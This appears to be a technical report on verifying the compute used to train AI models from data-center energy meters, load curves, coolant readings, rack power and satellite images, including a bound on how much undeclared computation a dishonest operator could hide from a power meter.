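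The *Model Documentation Form* in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) has fields for a model's training compute, which the energy-reporting rules for data centers don't cover, as well as its training energy in megawatt-hours and the number of days each type of chip was used in training. Developers give this information to the EU's AI Office only on request, and the office must keep it confidential. The compute and chip-days are enough to calculate the MFU, so the energy figure can serve as a separate check.

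However, the check is worthless if the developer didn't measure the energy. The form allows a developer that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from the computational resources it used. Dividing compute by that estimate returns the conversion rate the developer assumed. An independent meter would avoid this circularity if it covered the training run and little else.

### When the operator is not honest

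The estimates so far assume that the operator is honest about its chips and its work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) drop that assumption in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and calculate how much undeclared computing a power meter could not rule out. They assume that the meter is perfectly accurate, that the operator can't tamper with it, and that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran.

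Their model splits power into two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes idle draw and cooling. The meter records only the total, so a few operations that each use a lot of energy can produce the same reading as many that each use little. The verifier knows only the range that the true energy per operation could fall in.

The model has these inputs:

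- D is the number of declared operations.
- L and H are the lowest and highest energy that a declared operation might plausibly need.
- U is the lowest energy that an undeclared operation might need.
- W is the width of the range of possible overhead energy.
- M is the number of operations the machine could do in the period at its peak rate, in the declared number format.

A verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could explain, up to the point where every declared operation costs H and the overhead is at its highest. If the declared operations actually cost only L and the overhead was at its lowest, the difference is energy that could have powered undeclared work. The largest number of undeclared operations that this energy allows is:

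(D × (H − L) + W) ÷ U

The chips also need time for the extra work. If the declared work takes up a share h of the machine's peak capacity (h = D ÷ M), only 1 − h is left. Undeclared work in a faster number format could fit more operations into that time, by a factor γ. Kimpson and colleagues express both limits as shares of M and take the smaller one as their bound, β:

β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and (1 − h) × γ

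Here s = (H − L) ÷ U and b = W ÷ (U × M). More declared work makes the energy limit looser and the time limit tighter, so β is largest where the two are equal. For the values that Kimpson and colleagues measured, this maximum is:

β* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

A β* of 1 means that the meter readings can't rule out a number of undeclared operations equal to the machine's peak rate in the declared format multiplied by the length of the period. β* can exceed 1 when undeclared work uses a faster format.

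Kimpson and colleagues measured the ranges on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, using the chip's built-in energy counter. They timed matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data values by a factor of nearly 2, and the memory location by only 4%. They couldn't control the chip's clock speed, and therefore couldn't control its voltage. Based on device physics, they assumed that voltage could add another factor of 1.5, but they left that factor out of the calculated bound.

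Across all the combinations, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows the range to 1.10–2.19 picojoules. Within that range, the same chip doing the same kind of arithmetic in the same format performed 460 to 910 billion operations per joule, depending almost entirely on the numbers it multiplied. The least energy an undeclared operation used was 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead could vary by about 41 watts.

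These inputs give a β* of 1.16, reached when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. If undeclared work also had to use 16-bit numbers, β* would be 0.66.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most helpful to a dishonest operator at the same time. To see how much of the gap an operator could use in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs with runs that contained undeclared work but drew about the same energy. The energy check failed to flag undeclared work equal to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this kind of meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

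More information lowers the bound. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β* |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it on trusted hardware at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| That undeclared work needs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads the team measured | 0.071 |
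| That the overhead is that of a chip in active use | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 depends on knowing the operator's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing it is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, rerunning the declared work leaves β* at about 1. They also assumed, rather than measured, how closely the verifier's hardware would match the operator's. The two lowest figures depend on assumptions about what a dishonest operator would do that no one can check with a meter.

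Those assumptions are fairly reasonable. The operations that used the least energy in the measurements multiplied zeros, which is not useful computation, and the language-model workloads used about five times as much energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues also think that anyone secretly training a frontier model would very likely use 16-bit numbers. Under that assumption, β* would be 0.23 if a rerun succeeded.

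Other simplifications make the bound too optimistic. The meter in a real data center would also record conversion losses and cooling, which would widen the overhead range. A wider range of clock speeds would widen the range of energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips, and it is not yet known how to extend the bound to a building full of them.

The bound is weak mainly because the operator controls most of the factors that determine energy per operation, and the meter records none of them. The verifier can rerun declared work to estimate how much energy it should use, but can't do the same for work they don't know exists. Ordinary training also leaves plenty of spare capacity. The worst case, at 42% of capacity, is near the middle of the 20–60% MFU range that Erben and colleagues consider typical. Throughout that range, the calculated bound stays above two-thirds of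 the machine's capacity.

More frequent readings wouldn't help in this model, because energy per operation and overhead can vary freely from moment to moment. But real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modeled those limits could learn more from a detailed load curve.

Even the lowest bound in the table may be too high for a large site. Nobody has shown that the A100 result applies to the illustrative 100-megawatt site, but if it did, 0.059 of the site's peak capacity would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold.

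### Ceiling, plausibility check or confirmation

Total energy is most useful for setting a ceiling on compute. The verifier should choose the assumptions that give the highest estimate: a PUE of 1, an MFU of 100%, the most efficient chip that could be on site and the fastest number format suitable for training. On these assumptions, H100s using 8-bit numbers would need at least 1,500 megawatt-hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation varies about twofold with the data, so a cautious verifier might halve that to 750. A site that used less energy than this and had no chips newer than the H100 almost certainly didn't perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The ceiling holds even if the operator lies about its workload, but only if the meter covers every source of power, including on-site generators, and the verifier is right about the newest chips on site. It works best for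 small sites, because the ceiling for a large site is far above any likely limit on compute.

Energy can also show whether a declaration is plausible. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's size and the amount of training data. At 1.05 kilowatts per chip and an MFU of 20–60%, the run would need 19,000–56,000 megawatt-hours of IT energy. At 40% MFU, it would need 28,000 megawatt-hours and last 68 days, in line with the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say is usual for large runs. A metered total of 5,000 megawatt-hours would contradict the declaration, since even chips running at their peak rate would need 11,000. A total of 40,000 megawatt-hours would be consistent with the declaration, but also with a run that used half the compute at half the MFU.

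Erben and colleagues propose a similar comparison for enforcing the AI Act. Regulators would check a developer's estimates of its compute against an estimate based on the energy it used. A more than tenfold disagreement would count as evidence of non-compliance, since even honest estimates made with two different methods can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues warn that the comparison can't detect fraud when all the figures come from the developer, which could falsify them consistently. A meter outside the developer's control would make such falsification harder, but the hardware's efficiency would still be uncertain.

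Total energy is not enough to confirm that a particular training run took place or that it was the size the operator declared. The 83 megawatts of IT load at the illustrative site could come from 79,000 H100s training a model, the same chips running a model for users, or nearly 360,000 idle H100s.

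## What hourly and minute-by-minute load curves show

Hourly or minute-by-minute meter readings form a load curve, which shows when a site's load rose, how steady it stayed and when it fell. An annual energy total lacks this detail and can be the same whether the site's chips trained one model for four months or served users all year. A verifier can use the curve to date a long training run, find the longer stops in it and estimate how much of the site was in use, but the curve is much weaker evidence of how efficiently the chips worked.

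### Steps, gaps and daily rhythms

A long training run begins with a step up from idle power and ends with a step down. Between those steps, according to Mughees and colleagues, hourly readings resemble those of a large, fairly constant industrial load. If most of the chips go idle together, the site's power falls within seconds toward a floor of 20–25% of full load. Serving users produces daily and weekly cycles, with occasional surges when an event brings many users at once.

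Load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, can be similar for an inference cluster and a training cluster that sits idle for part of the day. In the simulated days in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), training had a load factor of 98.7%, inference 92.3% and a mixture of the two 95.4%. But a training cluster that idled at 25% of full load for a tenth of the day would have a load factor of 92.5%, about the same as inference. The timing of the dips is more informative, because user demand falls at night while hardware can fail at any hour.

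Measured curves from large training sites are scarce. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) notes that researchers lack open data linking workloads and their events to detailed power readings. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 2021 records from a 448-GPU cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It averages GPU power by the minute and by the hour, leaves out cooling and the rest of each server, and assumes each GPU without a job draws 40 watts.

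The hourly curve shows that the cluster emptied for about a day every two to five weeks, which fits scheduled maintenance. In mid-May, the average number of GPUs in use rose from about 250 to 350. Jobs longer than a day took up 70% of the GPU time, and the load varied little with the time of day.

Single jobs were harder to follow in the load curve. The cluster's load averaged 31 kilowatts and once changed by 28 kilowatts in five minutes. Changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained only 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes, and the rest came from jobs that were already running.

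### From one server to a whole site

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) measured the power use of jobs on Kestrel, a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each of its GPU servers has four H100s and two CPUs, with a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts. The team read the chips' built-in sensors ten times a second. An idle server drew about 420 watts, or 12% of its rating. This is well below Mughees and colleagues' floor, probably in part because the sensors don't cover fans and network equipment.

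| Job | Servers | Power profile | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adapting a finished model to a new task) | 2–16 | A ramp-up of about three minutes, then rapid fluctuations with occasional quiet periods | 30 minutes on 16 servers, 86 on two |
| Training the image generator Stable Diffusion | 1–16 | Wide swings, from 12 to 48 kilowatts on 16 servers, especially while the job generated test images | 24 minutes on 16 servers, several hours on one |
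| Llama 3 70B answering a fixed batch of prompts | 1 | A very fast rise to as much as 2.8 kilowatts, then a steady or falling load | 10–85 seconds |
| Llama 3 70B answering a continuous stream of prompts | 1 | Power that rises with demand and levels off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 prompts per second, with sudden drops | Three-minute samples |

During the ramp-up, the fine-tuning job loaded the model and prepared its data. A minute-by-minute meter would capture the ramp-up in about three readings, but an hourly meter would miss it. On 16 servers, the entire job would raise only one or two hourly readings.

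To estimate the load curve of a whole site, Vercellino and colleagues built a simulation with four steps:

1. It generates a year of jobs, using records from Shanghai AI Lab for their type, size and time of day, and Kestrel's own records for seasonal changes.
2. It starts each job, in order of arrival, as soon as enough servers are free.
3. It gives each busy server a power profile from the Kestrel measurements and each idle server 420 watts.
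4. It adds up the power of all the servers, minute by minute.

For a site that serves users, the simulation instead uses the daily and weekly pattern of requests in data that Microsoft published. It calculates how many servers the site needs to answer requests within about ten seconds, then assigns each server the power that Kestrel's servers drew at that request rate.

The team simulated a 10-megawatt site with 2,840 servers for training and fine-tuning, and a 1-megawatt site with 284 servers for inference. Neither power figure includes cooling.

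| Average share of servers in use | Training site, average load | Training site, peak load | Inference site, average load | Inference site, peak load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 6.08 MW | 0.26 MW | 0.46 MW |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 7.34 MW | 0.39 MW | 0.80 MW |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 7.31 MW | 0.53 MW | 0.80 MW |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 7.32 MW | 0.66 MW | 0.80 MW |

Even with every server in use, the training site drew only about 73% of its rated power and the inference site 80%. A verifier who divided the load by the rating would wrongly conclude that about a quarter of the training site was idle.

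Load at both sites followed a daily rhythm. At the training site, it tended to rise after 8 a.m., as people submitted jobs, and peaked after 4 p.m. At the inference site, it rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. At 80% average use, both curves flattened because the servers were often full. Jobs at the training site then queued for an average of 6.5 hours, and the inference site failed to answer about 15% of requests. So neither a daily rhythm nor a flat curve proves whether a site trains models or serves users.

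The level of the load isn't enough to tell training from inference either. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which models the load behind a single meter, assumes that inference draws less power on average than training. But in Vercellino and colleagues' simulation, a fully used inference server drew about 2.8 kilowatts, while a server at the training site averaged 2.5. Their fine-tuning jobs handled one example at a time on each GPU and kept part of the model's data in ordinary memory, which probably lowered the GPUs' power draw, and a well-optimized training run would draw more.

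The simulated training site also ran up to 10,000 small jobs a day, and their fluctuations in power draw partly cancelled out. At a site devoted to one frontier training run, thousands of servers would start and stop at once, so its load curve would have far larger steps.

### Reading the duration of a training run

The simplest case is a site that does a single training run and nothing else. Suppose it has 16,384 H100s, as many as Meta used for Llama 3. At about 0.97 kilowatts per GPU in training and 0.23 when idle, the IT load would be roughly 16 megawatts during the run and 4 before and after. With hourly readings, a verifier could proceed as follows:

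1. Subtract cooling, using data for the right season. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta site that budgets 300 kilowatts for cooling for every 2.7 megawatts of IT load. In summer, cooling briefly exceeded the planned level.
2. Identify the idle level (4 megawatts) and the full level (16), and take the midpoint, 10.
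3. Date the start of the run to the first hour when the average load exceeds 10 megawatts and stays there.
4. Date the end to the last hour above 10 megawatts before the load falls for longer than maintenance would explain, perhaps two days.
5. Add up the hours below 10 megawatts in between and subtract them to get the running time.

Short restarts don't affect the midpoint rule, because a stop has to last more than half an hour to pull an hourly average below 10 megawatts. An error of one hour at each end would be 0.15% of a 54-day run, and even daily readings would give its length to within about 4%. It is harder to establish that the plateau is a single training run and that the meter covers all of it.

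Most large sites run several jobs at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models the load behind one meter as the sum of a main training run, smaller training runs and fine-tuning jobs. If the 16,384 GPUs belonged to a 100-megawatt site, the start of the run would still add 12 megawatts, but another job of similar size could end in the same hour and cancel out the increase. One run could also follow another without a visible gap.

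Load may also fall gradually at the end of a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of further training after the main run. In each round, the model typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and a second model picked the best for it to learn from. Generating answers is inference, so the load curve of a site that did this work after the main run could show a series of smaller steps.

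A training run can also span more buildings than one meter covers. Ardestani and colleagues' site has 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs in five buildings of about 30 megawatts each, and it is part of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. A meter on one building would show roughly how long the run lasted but only a fraction of the energy it used. With minute-by-minute readings from every building, a verifier could look for simultaneous dips as a sign of a shared run, since a failure in ordinary synchronous training stops all the chips.

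Load curves would be harder to interpret for data centers that run both training and inference. If GPUs switched to serving users whenever training paused, the load would fall only by the difference in power between the two kinds of work. Meta's GB200 cluster can do both, although *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes AI data centers as commonly built for one or the other.

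Batteries and generators on site can keep the grid reading from following the chips' activity. If the chips at the example site stopped for ten minutes, 2 megawatt-hours would go unused. A battery installed to protect the grid from sudden changes could absorb that energy and keep the grid reading flat, provided it had enough spare capacity. For a full day's stop, it would need about 290 megawatt-hours.

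A meter at the grid connection can also appear to show a shutdown when the servers are still running on backup power. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in Virginia, when 1.5 gigawatts of data-center load left the grid within 82 seconds of a power-line fault. Automatic switches that protect equipment can cause such a drop. To tell whether the servers are still running, a verifier needs readings from generators and batteries as well as from the grid.

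### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

A training run can stop many times even when its load curve looks like a smooth plateau. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's main training phase, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the configuration and data, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

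Useful training still took up more than 90% of the time, so the lost time averaged less than 17 minutes per interruption, including work the chips had to repeat. Automation handled nearly all the failures, and only three required significant manual intervention.

With the example site's 16 megawatts in training and 4 when idle, a stop that falls within one reading would appear as follows:

| Meter reports every | Ten-minute stop | Two-minute stop |
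|---|---|---|
| Minute | Ten readings of 4 MW | Two readings of 4 MW |
| 15 minutes | One reading of 8 MW | One reading of 14.4 MW |
| Hour | One reading of 14 MW | One reading of 15.6 MW |
| Day | One reading of 15.9 MW | No visible change |

A ten-minute stop would show clearly on an hourly meter that covers only this cluster. The two-minute stop would lower the hourly reading by 2.5%, which other variation could hide. Meta saw training speed vary by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. Even the ten-minute stop would change the hourly reading for a whole 100-megawatt site by about 2%.

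No meter in the table would show what caused a stop. A broken GPU and a planned software update could produce the same dip, although a dip at the same hour every day suggests maintenance. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions, mostly to improve the code or test new settings. A curve with many restarts may therefore reflect active engineering more than poor hardware.

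Some failures barely change the load. In the ByteDance record, more than 10% of incidents were hangs, slowdowns or odd training results without a clear error message. One slow GPU can hold up thousands of others while they continue to draw power. After a crash, the chips run at full power to redo the work done since the last checkpoint, so the running time on a load curve overstates the time spent on new work.

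The time between stops in a training run is a poor guide to how many GPUs it uses. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The Llama 3 job used 16 times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often.

More recently, Salpekar and colleagues reported 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. The comparable rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Useful training rose to 95–97% of the time, so the dips in an hourly load curve would be even smaller.

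Salpekar and colleagues estimate that training on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for training. If the chips idled at 25% of full load during restarts, minute-by-minute readings would show the load repeatedly falling and recovering. Hourly readings would stay near 58% of full load, much like those from a site with more than half its servers idle.

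The proposed remedy divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others pause for about three minutes. This raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. Under the same assumption about idle power, the hourly load would rise to about 85% of its full level. A higher plateau in the load curve could therefore result from better recovery software, without any additional chips.

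### Power and the three kinds of utilization

Load curves are best at showing the share of capacity in use. A verifier who knows a site's idle load and its load with every server working can calculate the share with:

share in use = (measured load − idle load) ÷ (full load − idle load)

In Vercellino and colleagues' simulated training site, the idle load is 1.2 megawatts and the average load with every server busy is about 7.1. From an average load of 4.74 megawatts, the formula correctly estimates 60% utilization, partly because the simulation assigns fixed power profiles to busy servers. On the cluster that Yao and colleagues studied, power changes within jobs caused most of the variation in five-minute readings, so the formula is safer for weekly averages than for short intervals.

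The full load has to be measured, and an operator can change it. Ardestani and colleagues found that capping each GPU at 80% of its maximum power gave the most computing for the whole site, because the saved power could run additional GPUs. A plateau below the rated level may therefore be deliberate. The team also found that its rack meters consistently read too high, and corrected the readings using sensors on the upstream electrical panels.

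Power is a rougher guide to how busy a chip is, which ordinary monitoring software reports as "GPU utilization." Enskat and Wiesner found that utilization explained 67–87% of the variance in power on four types of NVIDIA GPU. On a fifth, the L4, it explained only 17%, because that chip already draws 64 of its 72 rated watts when idle.

Production records rarely allow the same comparison. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) uses an hourly record from 17 clusters that lists the GPU-hours assigned to jobs, the GPU-hours used and average chip activity. The record doesn't include electrical power, so the paper estimates it.

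MFU is the hardest of the three to infer from power. One reason, according to *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026), is that a GPU's power-management software raises the clock speed and voltage until the chip reaches its power limit or maximum frequency. Lighter work therefore runs at a higher clock speed, which uses up some of the power it would otherwise save.

For *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of H100s, keeping the work per GPU constant. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, useful arithmetic per GPU fell by 37% because the chips spent more time waiting for data from one another. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so FLOP per joule fell by a third. A verifier who converted energy to compute using the 128-GPU efficiency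 would overestimate the compute used in the 2,048-GPU run by half.

Waiting for memory has a similar effect. On an A100, Enskat and Wiesner's jobs that processed 128 training examples at a time did 70 times as much useful arithmetic per second as those that processed one, but drew only 1.6 times the power.

*Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that power fell with throughput in some runs that spread an image classifier's training over more GPUs. Power also tracks MFU closely while the number format and batch size stay the same. If a verifier knows that neither changed during a run, a change in the power plateau may indicate a change in MFU, even though the plateau's height doesn't reveal the MFU itself.

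## What cooling data and rack power say about chip generation

To convert a load curve into FLOP, a verifier has to know which chips are on site, and the operator may not want to disclose that. Each recent generation of NVIDIA's racks uses more power per cabinet and removes a larger share of its heat with liquid, so rack power and cooling data offer some evidence of which chips are installed.

### Recovering a rack's power from its coolant

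The heat that a coolant carries away follows from three quantities:

heat = coolant flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 4.19 kilojoules for water. Yang (2025), in *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook*, gives the inputs for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Eight of these racks draw 1.1 megawatts and need about 1,000 litres of coolant a minute, supplied at 40 °C. Liquid removes 87% of the heat and air removes the rest. One rack therefore draws about 138 kilowatts and receives 125 litres a minute. A verifier who didn't know the rack's power could recover it as follows:

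1. Convert the flow. For water, 125 litres a minute is 2.08 kilograms a second.
2. Subtract the supply temperature from the return temperature. Suppose the thermometers read 40.0 °C and 53.7 °C (a hypothetical return temperature, chosen to match the rack's specified power), a rise of 13.7 degrees.
3. Multiply 2.08 by 4.19 and by 13.7 to get about 120 kilowatts of heat in the liquid.
4. Divide by 0.87 to include the heat that leaves in the air, which gives 138 kilowatts.

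An error of half a degree in the temperature rise would shift the answer by about 5 kilowatts. A wrong liquid share would shift it more, since using the 80% that Yang gives for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, would give an estimate of 150 kilowatts. Many loops also contain antifreeze, which lowers the heat carried per litre, so a verifier who assumes pure water would overestimate the power.

Temperatures alone are not enough, because pumps can change speed. If the flow doubles when the power doubles, the temperature rise stays the same.

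The calculation is simpler for NVIDIA's newest rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, because all its heat goes into liquid. Its coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is hot water*. At that 10-degree rise, a rack drawing 227 kilowatts needs about 325 litres of coolant a minute.

Operators of such racks usually have the necessary data already. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) transfers heat from the racks' coolant loop to the building's, and NVIDIA's standard list of CDU readings includes flow, supply temperature and return temperature. But in Yang's layout, two CDUs serve an aisle of eight GPU racks, so their readings cover several racks at a time.

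### How quickly heat follows power

Dividing the volume of coolant in a loop by its flow rate gives a rough response time. If a rack and its pipes hold 20 litres, a flow of 125 litres a minute replaces the coolant in about 10 seconds. An aisle loop that holds 1,000 litres and has a flow of 1,000 litres a minute responds in about a minute. A building's loop, with long pipes and perhaps a tank, might take ten minutes. These volumes are assumptions, since sites differ widely.

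The table treats each loop as a single well-mixed tank. It shows how much the return temperature would respond to a change in power, as a share of its response to a permanent change of the same size.

| Change in power | Rack (10 seconds) | Aisle loop (1 minute) | Building loop (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cycle that repeats every three seconds | 5% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| Two-minute stop | 100% | 86% | 18% |
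| Ten-minute stop | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Stop of a full day | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real loops respond somewhat more slowly because cold plates and pipes also store heat, and the coolant takes time to travel from the rack to the thermometer. The aisle loop's time constant of one minute is close to the one to two minutes that Chaudhary and colleagues assumed for cooling power.

If a training cycle moves a GB300 rack's power up and down by half its full value, the return temperature would change by nearly 7 degrees if each power level lasted long enough. At three seconds per cycle, the temperature in the aisle loop changes by only about 0.05 degrees, which is too small for most industrial thermometers to detect. Sensors inside the GPU respond faster. Coolant readings can therefore show when a training run took place and when it had longer stops, but not the power swings within each training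 step.

### Comparing three generations

NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations have clearly different published specifications. Latif and colleagues metered an air-cooled H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Four such servers make a rack rated at about 41 kilowatts, in line with the "over 40kW" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia aims to solve AI's water consumption problems with direct-to-chip cooling*.

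NVIDIA's DGX GB200 rack, which uses Blackwell chips, consumes about 120 kilowatts, according to the *Hardware* chapter of the rack's guide (NVIDIA, August 2025). Liquid cools the processors and GPUs, while fans cool the network and storage devices. Yang's November 2025 figures are for the GB300, which uses an improved Blackwell chip called Blackwell Ultra.

In a June 2026 data sheet, NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack as fully liquid-cooled and designed for water entering at 45 °C, with no fans in its compute and switch trays. NVIDIA's planning guidance lists the rack's thermal design power as 227 kilowatts at its highest setting.

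| Rack | Generation | Date of specification | Power per rack | Heat removed by liquid at the chips | Coolant supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers with eight H100s each | Hopper | By 2024 | 41 kW | None | – |
| GB200 NVL72 | Blackwell | August 2025 | About 120 kW | 80% | – |
| GB300 NVL72 | Blackwell Ultra | November 2025 | About 138 kW | 87% | 40 °C |
| Four servers with eight B300s each | Blackwell Ultra | November 2025 | Up to 60 kW | None | – |
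| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rubin | June 2026 (cooling) | Up to 227 kW | 100% | 45 °C |

High rack power is the most useful of these clues. A rack that sustains 200 kilowatts can't be any of the Hopper or Blackwell racks in the table. Chip generation affects a compute estimate because Vera Rubin racks do roughly three times as much arithmetic per joule as H100 servers, at their peak rates for 8-bit numbers.

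A low power reading rules out much less than a high one. NVIDIA warns that thermal design power, a figure for planning cooling and wiring, does not predict how much power a workload will draw. Its software can also hold GPUs at a lower power setting that gives more performance per watt. A Vera Rubin rack running at 61% of its design power would draw the same 138 kilowatts as a GB300 rack. If an idle Vera Rubin rack drew 20% of its design power, it would draw about as much as a busy rack of H100s. A verifier should therefore compare racks by the highest power each reaches over several weeks, and treat the result as the oldest generation the rack could be.

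The share of heat removed by liquid can also mislead. The air-cooled B300 servers can have a water-cooled door on the back of the rack, fed through the same connections as a GB300. The door transfers most of the heat to water, even though air cools the chips. The H100 server at Brookhaven also stood in a cabinet with a water-cooled door. A verifier who measures only the building's water loop could mistake either system for a newer liquid-cooled rack.

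A supply temperature of 45 °C would suggest recent hardware, but a lower temperature is weak evidence of older hardware, because 45 °C is a design point and an operator can supply the same rack with cooler water. Hot water is also not unique to new chips. TechRadar notes that IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer in Zurich with 60 °C coolant 16 years earlier.

The range between idle and peak power may not reveal a chip's generation, because differences between servers could easily hide differences between generations. In two servers with the same GPU, the H100, idle power was 22% of the highest median power at Brookhaven but 12% of rated power at Kestrel, where the sensors left out the fans. A newer chip might switch off more of itself when idle, but NVIDIA's specifications for these racks don't include idle power.

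### Overlaps and mixed sites

The power draw of neighbouring chip generations overlaps even when every rack is full and busy. Supermicro lists an operating power of 125–135 kilowatts for its version of the GB200 rack, which falls between NVIDIA's 120 for the GB200 and the GB300's 138. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* rates a standard block of GB200 racks at 1.2 megawatts, and Yang's equivalent figure for the GB300 is 1.25, including the racks for storage and networking. A practical meter reading would not reliably distinguish the two.

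The number of GPUs is uncertain even when the chip generation is known. A Rubin edition of NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a standard rack that holds 64 GPUs in eight servers and draws about 225 kilowatts, almost the same as the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack. A verifier who counted racks and assumed the wrong type would miscount the GPUs by about an eighth.

If a hall mixes chip generations, readings from a meter that covers the whole hall can't show which ones it contains. A hypothetical hall with 20 GB300 racks, 10 Vera Rubin racks and 20 racks of H100 servers, all drawing the power in the table, would draw 5.85 megawatts, an average of 117 kilowatts per rack. Liquid at the chips would carry 80% of the heat. A hall of 50 GB200 racks would draw 6 megawatts with the same liquid share, so the readings would agree to within 3% even though the first hall has no GB200 racks.

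Meters on each rack would separate the three groups at once. They would also show how many racks of each kind the operator has, which operators keep confidential.

Some sites use more than one type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska uses four types of TPU, Google's own accelerator. NVIDIA's specifications would not help there.

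### Cooling, weather and the efficiency of the building

Separate meters for cooling and IT load show how the overhead changes with the weather. Suppose a site's IT load stays at 50 megawatts all year and its electrical losses at 2.5. In January, cooling takes 2.5 megawatts and the PUE is 1.10. In July, cooling takes 7.5 megawatts and the PUE is 1.20. If the chips achieve 400 billion FLOP per joule of IT energy, the site achieves 364 billion per joule of grid energy in January and 333 billion in July, although the chips' own efficiency hasn't changed.

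The PUE describes only the building. A site with an excellent PUE can run its chips at an MFU of 10%.

The way cooling power responds to the weather offers an indirect clue to the supply temperature. A dry cooler, which is a radiator with fans, can cool liquid only to slightly above the outside air temperature. A loop supplied at 20 °C therefore needs chillers on a mild day, while a 45 °C loop can run without them in much hotter weather. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, but one in Arizona to need it for much of the year. If cooling power stays low until the air is very warm, the site probably has a warm loop and racks that tolerate it. The clue is imperfect because fans and air-cooled equipment use a separate, colder loop with its own power demand.

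Water consumption is weaker evidence of chip generation. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* claims that the company's 45 °C design can cut water use to nearly zero, from roughly 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year with conventional cooling towers. But older sites with air-cooled chillers also use little water.

### What satellite images of cooling equipment show

Outsiders can estimate a site's power without any meter by looking at the cooling equipment from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public attempt. Analysts identify the type of cooling in a satellite image, then count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts those features into cooling capacity. Two formulas then give the site's power:

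IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is a ratio of power capacities rather than of energy use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

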